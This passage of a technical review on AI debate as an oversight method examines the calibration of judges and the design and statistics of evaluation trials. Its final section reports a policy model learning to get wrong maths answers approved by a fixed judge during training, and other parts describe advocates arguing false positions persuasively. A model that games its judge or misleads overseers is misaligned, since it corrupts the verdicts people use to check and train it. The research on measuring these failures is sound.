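Debate improved the Brier score by 0.041, of which 0.023 comes from the higher accuracy. The remaining 0.018 reflects better calibration, better discrimination, or both. But the judges still scored worse after a debate than they would have by reporting 70% confidence every time. They remained overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

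Some of the poor scores may be due to the confidence scale, which was ambiguous because it started at 0. A person who gave a rating of 10 to mean "I'm guessing" would have been scored as 90% sure of being wrong.

Consultancy did much more harm. People changed 75% of their mistaken verdicts when a consultant rightly argued against them, but they also changed 51% of their correct verdicts when a consultant wrongly did so. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to cope with a consultant who was wrong in half the sessions. Since a forced consultant is a weak baseline, the change from 0.272 to 0.231 is a more useful result than the gap between 0.231 and 0.335.

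Average results can improve even when some people become more certain of a mistake. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and by 9.9% with two advocates debating.

A comparison of confidence before and after a debate also needs a control group, because people may grow more confident simply by spending time on a question. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the topics online, half of them with research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the incorrect ones. This shows that checking an answer can raise confidence in it whether or not the answer is right. Neither group heard opposing advocates, so the result is not evidence against debate.

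The other experiment is closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered two-choice questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. They were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time (it was right on 75% of the questions). Everyone could talk to GPT-4 freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. The version published in March 2026 adds that these results apply only to the simple methods tested and imply little about more elaborate ones.

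### When the surest judges are wrong

The most discouraging result comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026), in which 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, without changing the facts of the case.

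The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. It did so whether that side was right or wrong. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Of the 107 who chose 6 or 7, fewer than half had identified the culprit, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between confidence levels. More confident people were slightly more likely to have sided with the altered speeches, though the trend was barely significant.

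From the published figures, about 52% of all participants were right, barely better than chance. With 107 people, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the most confident group was probably no worse than the rest. The result is better read as a failure of discrimination than as evidence that high confidence after a debate is a bad sign in general. People were guessing, and their confidence didn't indicate who was right. A well-calibrated group would have reported very little confidence.

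The debates were also unusually misleading. The researchers chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. They kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. These debates resemble the trick questions in the two-advocate model, where the wrong side has good material. Since everyone read a debate, the experiment can't show whether people would have been better or worse calibrated without one.

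Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the gap to speaking order, but the stories in which the correct side went first may have been easier. There were only four stories, the correct side went first in two of them, and the order within each story never changed. Among people who explained their reasoning, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

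### Very little is known about model judges

These results may not hold for a language model. The people in the story experiments had training or feedback, and some had a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. A model judge usually has none of these and tends to be overconfident even before the advocates present their arguments.

The most direct evidence is in an appendix to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts that the human judges had read and used its token probabilities as its confidence. It was overconfident after both debates and consultancies, whereas the human judges were underconfident after debates. When its least confident verdicts were set aside, the rest were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, whatever share was kept. After consultancy, even its most confident verdicts were not especially accurate.

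GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated on debates in which a person had asked questions between rounds. The researchers suspect that it inferred the person's opinion from those questions, so the better calibration may not come from the debate itself.

They also swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when the swap reversed its verdict, but in a quarter of cases it stayed more than 98% confident despite the reversal. Averaging each answer's probability across the two orders would bring such cases close to 50%.

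This result comes from one old model on one task, and it compares debate with consultancy rather than a judge's confidence before and after a debate. Rahman and colleagues also ran their COVID-19 debates with model judges, but reported only those judges' accuracy, which was 69.8% for GPT-4o and up to 78.5% when it played the part of one of the human participants. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) studies models that state their confidence while debating one another, and finds that recalibrating with Platt scaling consistently reduced their calibration error in the final round. That suggests recalibration is still useful after a debate, but the paper does not compare the models' calibration before and after debating. Carro and colleagues' 2026 work on selective accuracy after debate, described in the next section, is also relevant.

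There seems to be almost no published evidence on whether hearing two advocates improves a current model judge's Brier score or calibration error. It may make them worse, because written reasoning tends to push a judge's token probabilities towards 0 or 1, and some judges abandon correct verdicts when challenged. A judge that reads two speeches and then writes its own analysis could have both problems.

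Until someone measures this properly, it is best to treat the confidence a model reports after a debate as a raw number that needs correcting. The correction should be fitted to labelled verdicts that the judge gave after debates. A correction fitted to the same judge working alone might not work after a debate, because the advocates change both its accuracy and its confidence.

### Whether an advocate's own confidence helps

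Besides the judge's confidence, a debate has another possible signal. Advocates are language models too, and the probabilities of the words they write might reveal a weak argument. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues tested this on school essay scoring in *The Confident Liar* (2026). One GPT-4o-mini model, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores, and another, the Auditor, looked for faults in that argument.

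GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning in each speech and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions. Keramati and colleagues tested how well a speech's token probabilities predicted these flags, and obtained an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. The average correlation between the token probabilities and the reasoning grades was about twice as high for the Constructor (0.335) as for the Auditor (0.177).

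The Auditor's words were less predictable for most of the speech. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supporting argument follows a more settled path, while a critic has many objections to choose from. A low-probability word in a critic's speech may therefore mean only that the critic could have raised a different point.

The flags come from another model, and nobody checked them against a known answer, so these figures don't measure whether the final verdict was right. The figures are also probably too high. The researchers tried many ways of summarizing the token probabilities, over different parts of each speech, then picked the strongest result for each of two essay sets and reported the average. Some of those summaries would have looked useful by chance. The researchers call the results preliminary and plan to extend the tests to maths and factual questions.

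Token probabilities would be most useful in a debate for catching critics that invent faults, as some did in the programming experiments. But they appear to be least reliable for critics, if the difference between the roles holds up.

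## Telling a settled disagreement from a confident one

Comparing a judge's confidence before and after a debate shows how much the judge's view changed. To find out whether the debate settled a disagreement, researchers need to make the same comparison for parties who started on opposite sides.

### Two groups and four endings

Suppose two equally large groups of judges read the same debate about a true claim. Before reading it, one group gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. The table shows four ways this could end, with the Brier score averaged over the two groups (lower is better).

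| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Average belief | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.340 |
| Settled | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.073 |
| Shared doubt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Polarized | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.505 | 0.426 |
| Agreed on an error | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.606 |

The gap alone is misleading. It ranks shared doubt first and agreement on an error second, ahead of the ending where both groups moved towards the truth. The average alone is no better, because it barely differs between shared doubt and polarization. The Brier score combines the two:

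Brier = (1 − m)² + (g/2)²

where m is the average belief in the truth and g is the gap. The first part falls when the groups move towards the truth, and the second falls when they move together. Shared doubt improves the score from 0.340 to 0.250 purely by closing the gap, although the groups taken together are no closer to the truth. So it's worth reporting both parts as well as the total.

If nobody knows the answer, m can't be scored, and a settled disagreement looks the same as agreement on an error. The test therefore needs questions with known answers.

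A debate can succeed and still leave a gap between the two groups. Suppose it contains one good argument, and both groups recognize that the argument is four times as likely to come up if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying each group's odds by 4 moves the first group's probability from 0.80 to 0.94 and the second's from 0.20 to 0.50. They are still 0.44 apart, but both have updated correctly. In the polarized ending, the groups moved in opposite directions, so they must have disagreed about which side the arguments favored.

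Any version of this test should look at individual beliefs as well as the group average, because an average of 0.5 can mean that everyone is unsure or that half the group is certain of each answer. It should also include a comparison group that answers twice without reading a debate, because people picked for an extreme first answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if they read nothing in between.

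### Debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, looked at how confident the debaters themselves were. They had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. With each speech, the debater bet between 0 and 100 that it would win, and the researchers treated the bet as a probability. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100.

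They ran four sets of 60 debates. In one set, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable.

| | Opening | Rebuttal | Final | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds are even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
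| Copies, bets made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Average confidence rose in every set. In the set that paired different models, the rise was statistically clear for nine of the ten models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's confidence fell slightly.

The rise from 50.0% to 57.1% among copies told that the odds were even is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. About half of it came from two models that started at 36% and 43%, so part of their rise was a correction toward 50%. The final average, which was 7 points too high, is a better measure of overconfidence in that set.

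Prasad and Nguyen say the models made the public bets without being told the odds, but the prompt they print for that set includes a statement that each side has exactly a 50% chance. If they used the printed prompt, telling models the odds worked in one set and had almost no effect in another.

The paper uses the figure 61.7% with two different thresholds. It is correct as the share of debates between different models in which both sides ended above 75%. The paper also gives it as the share of all 240 debates in which both sides ended above 50%, but the correct figure there is 87.5%. The 61.7% leaves out debates in which one side ended between 51% and 75% and the other ended higher. In debates between different models, both sides always ended above 50%.

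One objection to these results is that a debater can be confident of winning without believing its side is right. It might expect to win because it argued well or because its side is easier to defend. The debates were about policy questions with no known answer, and the researchers assigned the sides. So the experiment shows that models misjudged their chances of winning, but it can't show whether their disagreement about the motion was settled.

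The bets may not be reliable as probabilities either. As the researchers describe the rules, the winner gets its own bet plus its opponent's, and the loser forfeits its bet. If the winner's own bet is just its stake returned, the best strategy is to bet nothing. If it counts as extra winnings, a debater with any chance above 50% should bet everything, so neither version rewards an honest probability. The models still seem to have treated the bets as probabilities. For example, o3-mini opened with exactly 50 every time when told that the odds were even.

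Another objection is that each debater placed its bet before it could read the speech its opponent was writing in the same round, so the two sides had different information. Both could then reasonably be above 75%, which Prasad and Nguyen claim is impossible. Two poker players can each hold a strong hand and have good reason to expect to win. But over many hands their confidence should average 50%, whatever each player can see, because each hand has one winner. An average of 83.3% over 120 final bets is therefore clear overconfidence, and the averages are better evidence of it than the number of debates in which both sides were above 75%.

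The models are also old, since the experiments ran between February and May 2025 with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size or benchmark scores, so newer models may not be better, but this would need testing. People are overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

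When models were told to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could, their confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. It was still 20 points too high on average, so the instruction limited the increase but did not remove their initial overconfidence.

The researchers decided not to rely on the AI judges' verdicts to check the debaters' bets, which seems right. Six judges, two copies each of three models, decided the 60 debates between different models. They were unanimous in only 23. In seven, they split three to three, and the total of their stated confidence decided the winner. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions. Two of the three judge models had also taken part as debaters. If the verdicts were sound, a debater that opposed the motion and bet 72% would have been well calibrated.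 If the judges simply favored that side, the bet would still have predicted their decision, but it would not have reflected the quality of the arguments.

### Judges who began on opposite sides

Judges decide which answer is correct, so their beliefs fit the test better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to applying it in full. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. They first asked people for a general belief, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Each person then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft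 don't exist should lean towards the second.

Each person then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. About half had started with the true general belief and half with the false one.

Before any debate, the models already chose the true statement most of the time (about 85% for Claude Sonnet 4). To create disagreement, the researchers wrote either the true or the false general belief into the judge's instructions.

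The table gives the share of judges who chose the true statement, before and after. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the true belief are calculated from the published averages.

| Judge and protocol | Began with true belief | Began with false belief | Gap, in points | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.7 → 25.8 | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 22.9 → 24.0 | 51.3% → 48.8% |
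| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78.3 → 85.4 | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 81.0 → 54.0 | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 69.7 → 93.9 | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93.4 → 79.8 | 50.3% → 60.1% |

People who read a debate moved closer to each other and to the truth. Of the 92 readers, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the change within each group was not. The group that began with the false belief also had more room to improve.

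The debate only partly settled the disagreement. Afterward, most people who began with the false belief still chose the false statement, and their average confidence was 69.6%, slightly higher than the other group's 66.2%.

After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4%, but their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, their confidence rose less, from 58.2% to 67.9%. Measuring only confidence would therefore have made consultancy seem more effective than debate.

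Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more often right, though the most confident people were still overconfident. In a sample that pooled the debate readers with people from a later group experiment, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. Among verdicts with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total, which means about 56% of the rest were right. With the detective stories in the previous section, by contrast, the most confident people were no more accurate than the others.

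To test whether people had learned something general, the researchers also asked them about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the statement they saw beforehand. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transferred, mainly because the result was close to the 57.6% for people asked about the same statement. But the experiment was too small to show whether learning transferred, because 58.4% was not clearly above chance and the margin of error on the comparison was about 14 points either way.

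### Model judges that moved apart

Claude Sonnet 4 moved toward whichever belief it had been given. The shifts were small and not statistically clear when the judge was asked about the debated statement. They were larger when it was asked about a related statement. Accuracy on the related statement rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the true belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with the false one. These changes were statistically significant, though without a correction for the number of tests.

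Claude's verdicts moved apart, but its confidence fell in both groups, from 86.6% to 82.2% with the true belief and from 82.8% to 79.9% with the false one. The disagreement was still confident, since both groups remained around 80% sure of mostly opposite answers. It differs from the polarized ending in the first table, where both sides also became more certain.

Claude's results under consultancy show why the gap is misleading. The gap shrank by 27 points, more than for any other judge in the table, but overall accuracy fell slightly. The consultant defended each statement half the time, and Claude tended to agree with the consultant whatever it had believed at the start, so both groups moved towards the middle, though they still ended 54 points apart.

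GPT-5.2 diverged much more than Claude did. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its mistakes when given the false belief, but still chose the false statement in about four of five cases after the debate, with an average confidence of 87.8%. GPT-4o improved with either belief, and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed.

These results may reflect obedience more than belief, as the researchers acknowledge. The instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that follows only the first part will defend the false belief whatever it reads. GPT-5.2's results give good reason to suspect this. When its instructions assigned no belief, the same debates raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It could apparently learn from the arguments, yet when told to hold the false belief, it moved further from the truth.

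They also tried changing the internal activations of three small open models to make them lean towards one belief without giving them an instruction to obey. Used alone, this produced the intended answer only 58.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for written instructions, so it was too weak to replace them. A more convincing test would use models that disagree without being told to.

Without assigned beliefs, there was little disagreement to settle, and the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five large models to improve clearly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that Claude may have been too close to the debaters in ability and the small models too weak to assess their arguments, but they didn't vary the gap in ability directly.

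### When judges discuss their verdicts

Discussion can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, though the increase was not statistically clear. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Average confidence kept rising, from 65.8% after the debate to 71.1% after the discussion.

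Voting worked better. The researchers formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their votes without any discussion. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 show more clearly how agreement can grow without accuracy. Each panel had two judges who held one belief and one who held the other, and the majority was right in half the panels.

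| Share choosing the true statement | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true belief | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| Given the false belief | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| All judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

The debate pushed the two groups apart and the discussion brought them back together, but overall accuracy hardly changed at either step.

Conformity was the main cause. Judges in the minority changed their verdict during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that loss came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief, which suggests a lone mistaken judge sometimes blocked or reversed the right verdict.

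The researchers also report that wrong views spread more easily than right ones. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority gave up the true statement 25.8% of the time and adopted it 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive, which would be a problem for debate. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that judges given the false belief may have held it more firmly. When they accounted for confidence, the difference was not statistically clear.

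In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In seven-judge panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that fall could be chance. Minority judges in the mixed panels adopted the true statement 27.8% of the time and gave it up 11.1% of the time, while those in single-model panels gave it up more often than they adopted it.

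It isn't clear that diversity caused the improvement. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the effect of using several models can't be separated from that of the personas. Among the judges given the false belief, those in mixed panels followed it least closely before the debate, so the false side may have been weaker from the start.

Adding more judges didn't help. Panels of seven ended up about as accurate as panels of three, with or without mixed models.

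### Agreement between copies

Agreement among five judges is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far errors depart from independence. They ran the same judge several times on each item, took a majority vote, and estimated the correlation between the errors, ρ. A ρ of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the runs are always right or wrong together.

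The model they use gives each item its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Across items, q follows a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(p·s, (1 − p)·s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

where p is the accuracy of a single judge. When ρ is close to 1, q is close to 0 or 1 for almost every item, so the judges nearly all get an item right or nearly all get it wrong. Suppose each of five judges is right 70% of the time. This model gives the following accuracy for their majority vote:

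| Error correlation ρ | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% |
| 0.70 | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

Real judges were close to the last two rows. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy slightly, because when each vote is usually wrong, the majority is wrong more often than a single vote.

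Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, while predictions that used the estimated correlation were off by 0.8. Correlated errors therefore explain most of why extra votes add so little. When five copies of a judge agree and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, their agreement is little more evidence than a single verdict. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict, so using models from different developers at best reduces the problem.

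Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges exchange rebuttals. When they paired Qwen3 4B with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24.3 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the pair may simply have ended up with the stronger judge's verdicts, although gains like this look like disagreements settled in favor of the truth. If so, using GLM-5.1 alone would have been cheaper.

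Some apparent changes of verdict may also be recording errors. If the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded the verdict as A. If it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. A judge whose first answer was unreadable and whose second was correct could therefore appear to have changed its verdict because of the discussion. The researchers didn't save the original responses or count these failures, so they say that the gains can't be attributed to deliberation. A before-and-after test should record an unreadable answer as missing.

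### When people themselves are divided

Some questions have no single right answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) uses ten datasets of questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste, social customs and open scientific questions. For datasets with enough human answers, the researchers generally kept only questions where no more than 70% of people gave the same answer.

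Five models were tested in three roles. When a model answered a question directly and could call it debatable, it was fairly neutral. When it judged two answers defending opposite sides, or a debate between the two sides, it was much more likely to favor one side, even though it could declare a tie. Debate judges also tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating.

Part of the difference may come from the task. A model answering a question directly is asked for its own position, while a judge reads two responses of up to 100 words and is asked which is more helpful, accurate and detailed. The judge can prefer the better-argued response without taking its side on the question. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges did pay attention to reasoning and presentation, and that they gave very low scores to one-word answers such as "yes" or "no". Picking a winner here isn't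 always evidence of bias. It becomes a problem when someone treats the verdict as the answer to the question, for example by using it to train another model.

A neutral verdict isn't always best either. Suppose 60% of people enjoy live music more than recorded music. A judge that picks live music with 95% confidence overstates the agreement, but a judge that declares a tie hides that live music is more popular. Reporting 60% would be better than both. Scoring such a verdict requires knowing how people divide, and the benchmark has human answers for only four of its ten datasets.

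A good verdict on whether parallel universes exist is a cautious probability or a statement that the evidence doesn't decide the matter. Because this is a question of fact, the verdict shouldn't aim to match the share of people on each side. Whether it is proper to give a gift with both hands depends on the country, so the best response is to say so. Two judges who disagree about it may just be thinking of different countries, and may agree once the question names one.

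On a moral question, two groups may start at 0.8 and 0.2 and stay there after a good debate. That needn't be a failure, since nobody has shown that either group should move. The before-and-after test can still be useful if the judges say both what they think and what share of people would agree with them. The second answer can be checked against a survey, if someone has run one. Both groups could keep their own opinions and still learn that people are split 60 to 40. For a judge that is supposed to represent other people's preferences, estimating that split correctly is probably more important than which opinion it holds.

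## Testing an adversarial judge before relying on it

Whether advocates help has depended on the judge, the task and even the wording of the judge's prompt. A trial on several hundred labelled items can settle whether they will help a particular judge, which published results can't do.

The trial should test the decision the judge will make in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have given. Much of the correlation came from prompts where the answers were all fairly good or all fairly bad, and that part of the correlation doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

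### Five arms on the same answers

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a stronger model's answers are correct. The trial puts the same answers through five arrangements, or arms.

| Arm | What the judge reads | Explanation that debate rules out by beating this arm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | The question and the answer | Debate makes no difference |
| Answer-only, equal computation | The same, with as much computation as the debate uses | More computation would have done as well |
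| Consultancy | The answer and a defense by the model that wrote it | Any extra text from the stronger model would have done as well |
| Single critique | The answer and one critique, from a critic free to agree | One independent check would have done as well |
| Two opposing advocates | The answer, a case for it and a case against it | |

Repeated votes from one judge make poor use of the second arm's extra computation, because the judge mostly repeats its mistakes. A larger judge or a panel of different models using the same amount of computation is a fairer comparison.

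In the single critique, unlike the debate, the critic chooses its side and nobody replies to it. If the critique does better, the critic's decision to agree or disagree may be the reason. Recording that decision makes it possible to check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, which the earlier gains seemed to depend on.

Elasky and colleagues kept each initial answer the same across formats, so any difference came from what the judge read about the answer. They also compared formats only on problems where every format produced a valid result, so that a format wouldn't gain an advantage by failing on hard problems.

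Each arm runs twice. In the debate, the second run reverses the order of the speeches. If the judge compares two answers, the second run of every arm also reverses the order of the answers. Arms with nothing to reverse repeat unchanged. Averaging the two probabilities reduces the effect of order, and the unchanged repeats show how much results vary by chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, scored one trained model twice on the same 500 maths problems and got 74.85% and 73.90%.

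The last step is to recalibrate each arm by fitting a simple correction to its own verdicts, for which about 100 extra labelled items are enough. Evaluators then score the raw and corrected confidence on the remaining items. If debate has a better Brier score than answer-only judging before correction but not after it, the advocates only reduced the judge's overconfidence.

### Why 100 items are too few

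Because every arm judges the same items, only the items where two arms give different verdicts help to tell their accuracy apart. McNemar's test compares the number of verdicts that the advocates corrected with the number they spoiled. If b is the share they correct and c the share they spoil, the number of items needed is

n = [1.96 · √(b + c) + 0.84 · √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). Suppose advocates correct 10% of verdicts and spoil 5%, a gain of 5 points. Then

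n = [1.96 · √0.15 + 0.84 · √0.1475]² / 0.05² ≈ 470

The number of items needed depends on how many verdicts change as well as on the gain. If advocates correct 20% of verdicts and turn another 15% from right to wrong, the gain is still 5 points, but detecting it takes about 1,100 items. Using different items in each arm would require even more, about 1,250 per arm to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%.

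With 100 items, the same advocates would correct about ten verdicts and spoil about five. Advocates that made no difference on average would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 30% of the time. With 10 corrected and 5 spoiled, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 12.5. The trial would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the gain, so a null result is likely even if the advocates are useful.

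Comparing debate with each of the other four arms makes a false positive more likely. The Holm correction compensates by testing the smallest p-value at a stricter level, which is 1.25% for four comparisons. At that level, the original example needs about 670 items. Choosing one main comparison before the trial keeps the number at 470. Adding 100 items for recalibration brings the total to 570, or 5,700 results across five arms and two runs.

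Brier scores need a different method, because they change by different amounts on different items:

1. For each item, average the squared error over the two runs in each arm, then subtract one arm's average from the other's.
2. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
3. Average the differences in the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

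If the correction was fitted on only a few labels, each repetition should also redraw those labels and refit the correction. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

This comparison can reveal a benefit that accuracy misses. In the earlier probability model, a second advocate lowered the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.205 without changing accuracy. The change in score varies across items with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a test with about 320 items would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 100 items, the margin of error would be about 0.025, which is larger than the 0.020 improvement.

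### When a critique is worth buying and a debate is not

The best arm is the one with the lowest total cost, including the cost of its mistakes:

cost per answer = k + A · a + R · r

Here k is the price of a verdict, A the cost of a wrong approval, and R the cost of a wrong rejection. The variables a and r are the fractions of all verdicts that are wrong approvals and wrong rejections, respectively.

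Suppose a wrong approval costs $2 and a wrong rejection costs $0.50. Approving an answer is then worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above A/(A + R), or 80%. Each arm should use that threshold after recalibration, because a threshold of 50% would approve too much. Suppose the trial gives these results:

| | Price of a verdict | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Total cost per answer |
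|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | $0.01 | 12% | 6% | $0.280 |
| Single critique | $0.04 | 7% | 7% | $0.215 |
| Full debate | $0.08 | 6% | 7% | $0.235 |

The critique costs 3 cents more per answer than answer-only judging but saves 9.5 cents in mistakes. The debate costs another 4 cents and saves only 2 more. Someone who compared the debate with answer-only judging, but not with the critique, would choose the debate because its total cost is 23.5 cents per answer instead of 28. They would then pay 2 cents more per answer than if they had used the critique.

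If only the cost of a wrong approval changes, answer-only judging is cheapest below $0.70, the critique between $0.70 and $4, and the debate above $4. A team that uses verdicts as training rewards might reasonably set that cost high.

The debate's one-point gain in accuracy over a critique is also hard to establish, because the two usually lead to the same verdict. If the debate corrects 3% of the verdicts given after a critique and turns another 2% from right to wrong, it would take about 3,900 items to show that the gain isn't due to chance. A critique is the sensible default unless wrong approvals are very harmful.

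The trial's 570 labels cost $2,850 at $5 each. Moving from answer-only judging to the critique saves 6.5 cents per answer, so the savings cover the cost of the labels after about 44,000 verdicts.

### Why the result expires under training

A trial measures a judge on one mix of answers, but that mix changes when a model trains on the judge's verdicts, because the model learns to produce answers the judge approves.

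Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and the judge approves 90% of its right answers. The model's wrong answers come in two kinds. The judge approves 5% of the kind it usually catches and 80% of the kind it usually misses. At first, four in five wrong answers are the kind it catches, so the judge approves 20% of wrong answers overall. About 87% of the answers it approves are right.

Training rewards the kind of mistake the judge tends to miss almost as much as it rewards right answers. Suppose the model still gets 60% right after training, but nine in ten of its wrong answers are now of that kind. The judge would then approve 72.5% of wrong answers, and only 65% of the answers it approves would be right. The judge hasn't changed, but an 87% confidence that was calibrated before training would now be 22 points too high.

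In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured judge hacking with small models on school maths problems, keeping the judges fixed during training. A 3-billion-parameter judge approved 57% of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to test problems at the start and 91% after 150 training steps. The model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so at least 66 of every 91 approved answers were wrong by the end. Under a larger judge from the same family, approvals rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

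Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less. However, rewarding the 0.5-billion-parameter model for actually correct answers did not clearly raise its accuracy either. A weak judge is therefore a better explanation for the false approvals than for the model's lack of progress.

Calibration can survive some training, as Agnihotri and Kapoor found with a judge built by their own company. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,024 answers from other models, then kept that correction fixed while training a much smaller model for 100 steps. The judge's calibration error was 0.074 over the 25,600 answers the model wrote during training. Its average confidence stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, and there was no sign that the model was exploiting the judge.

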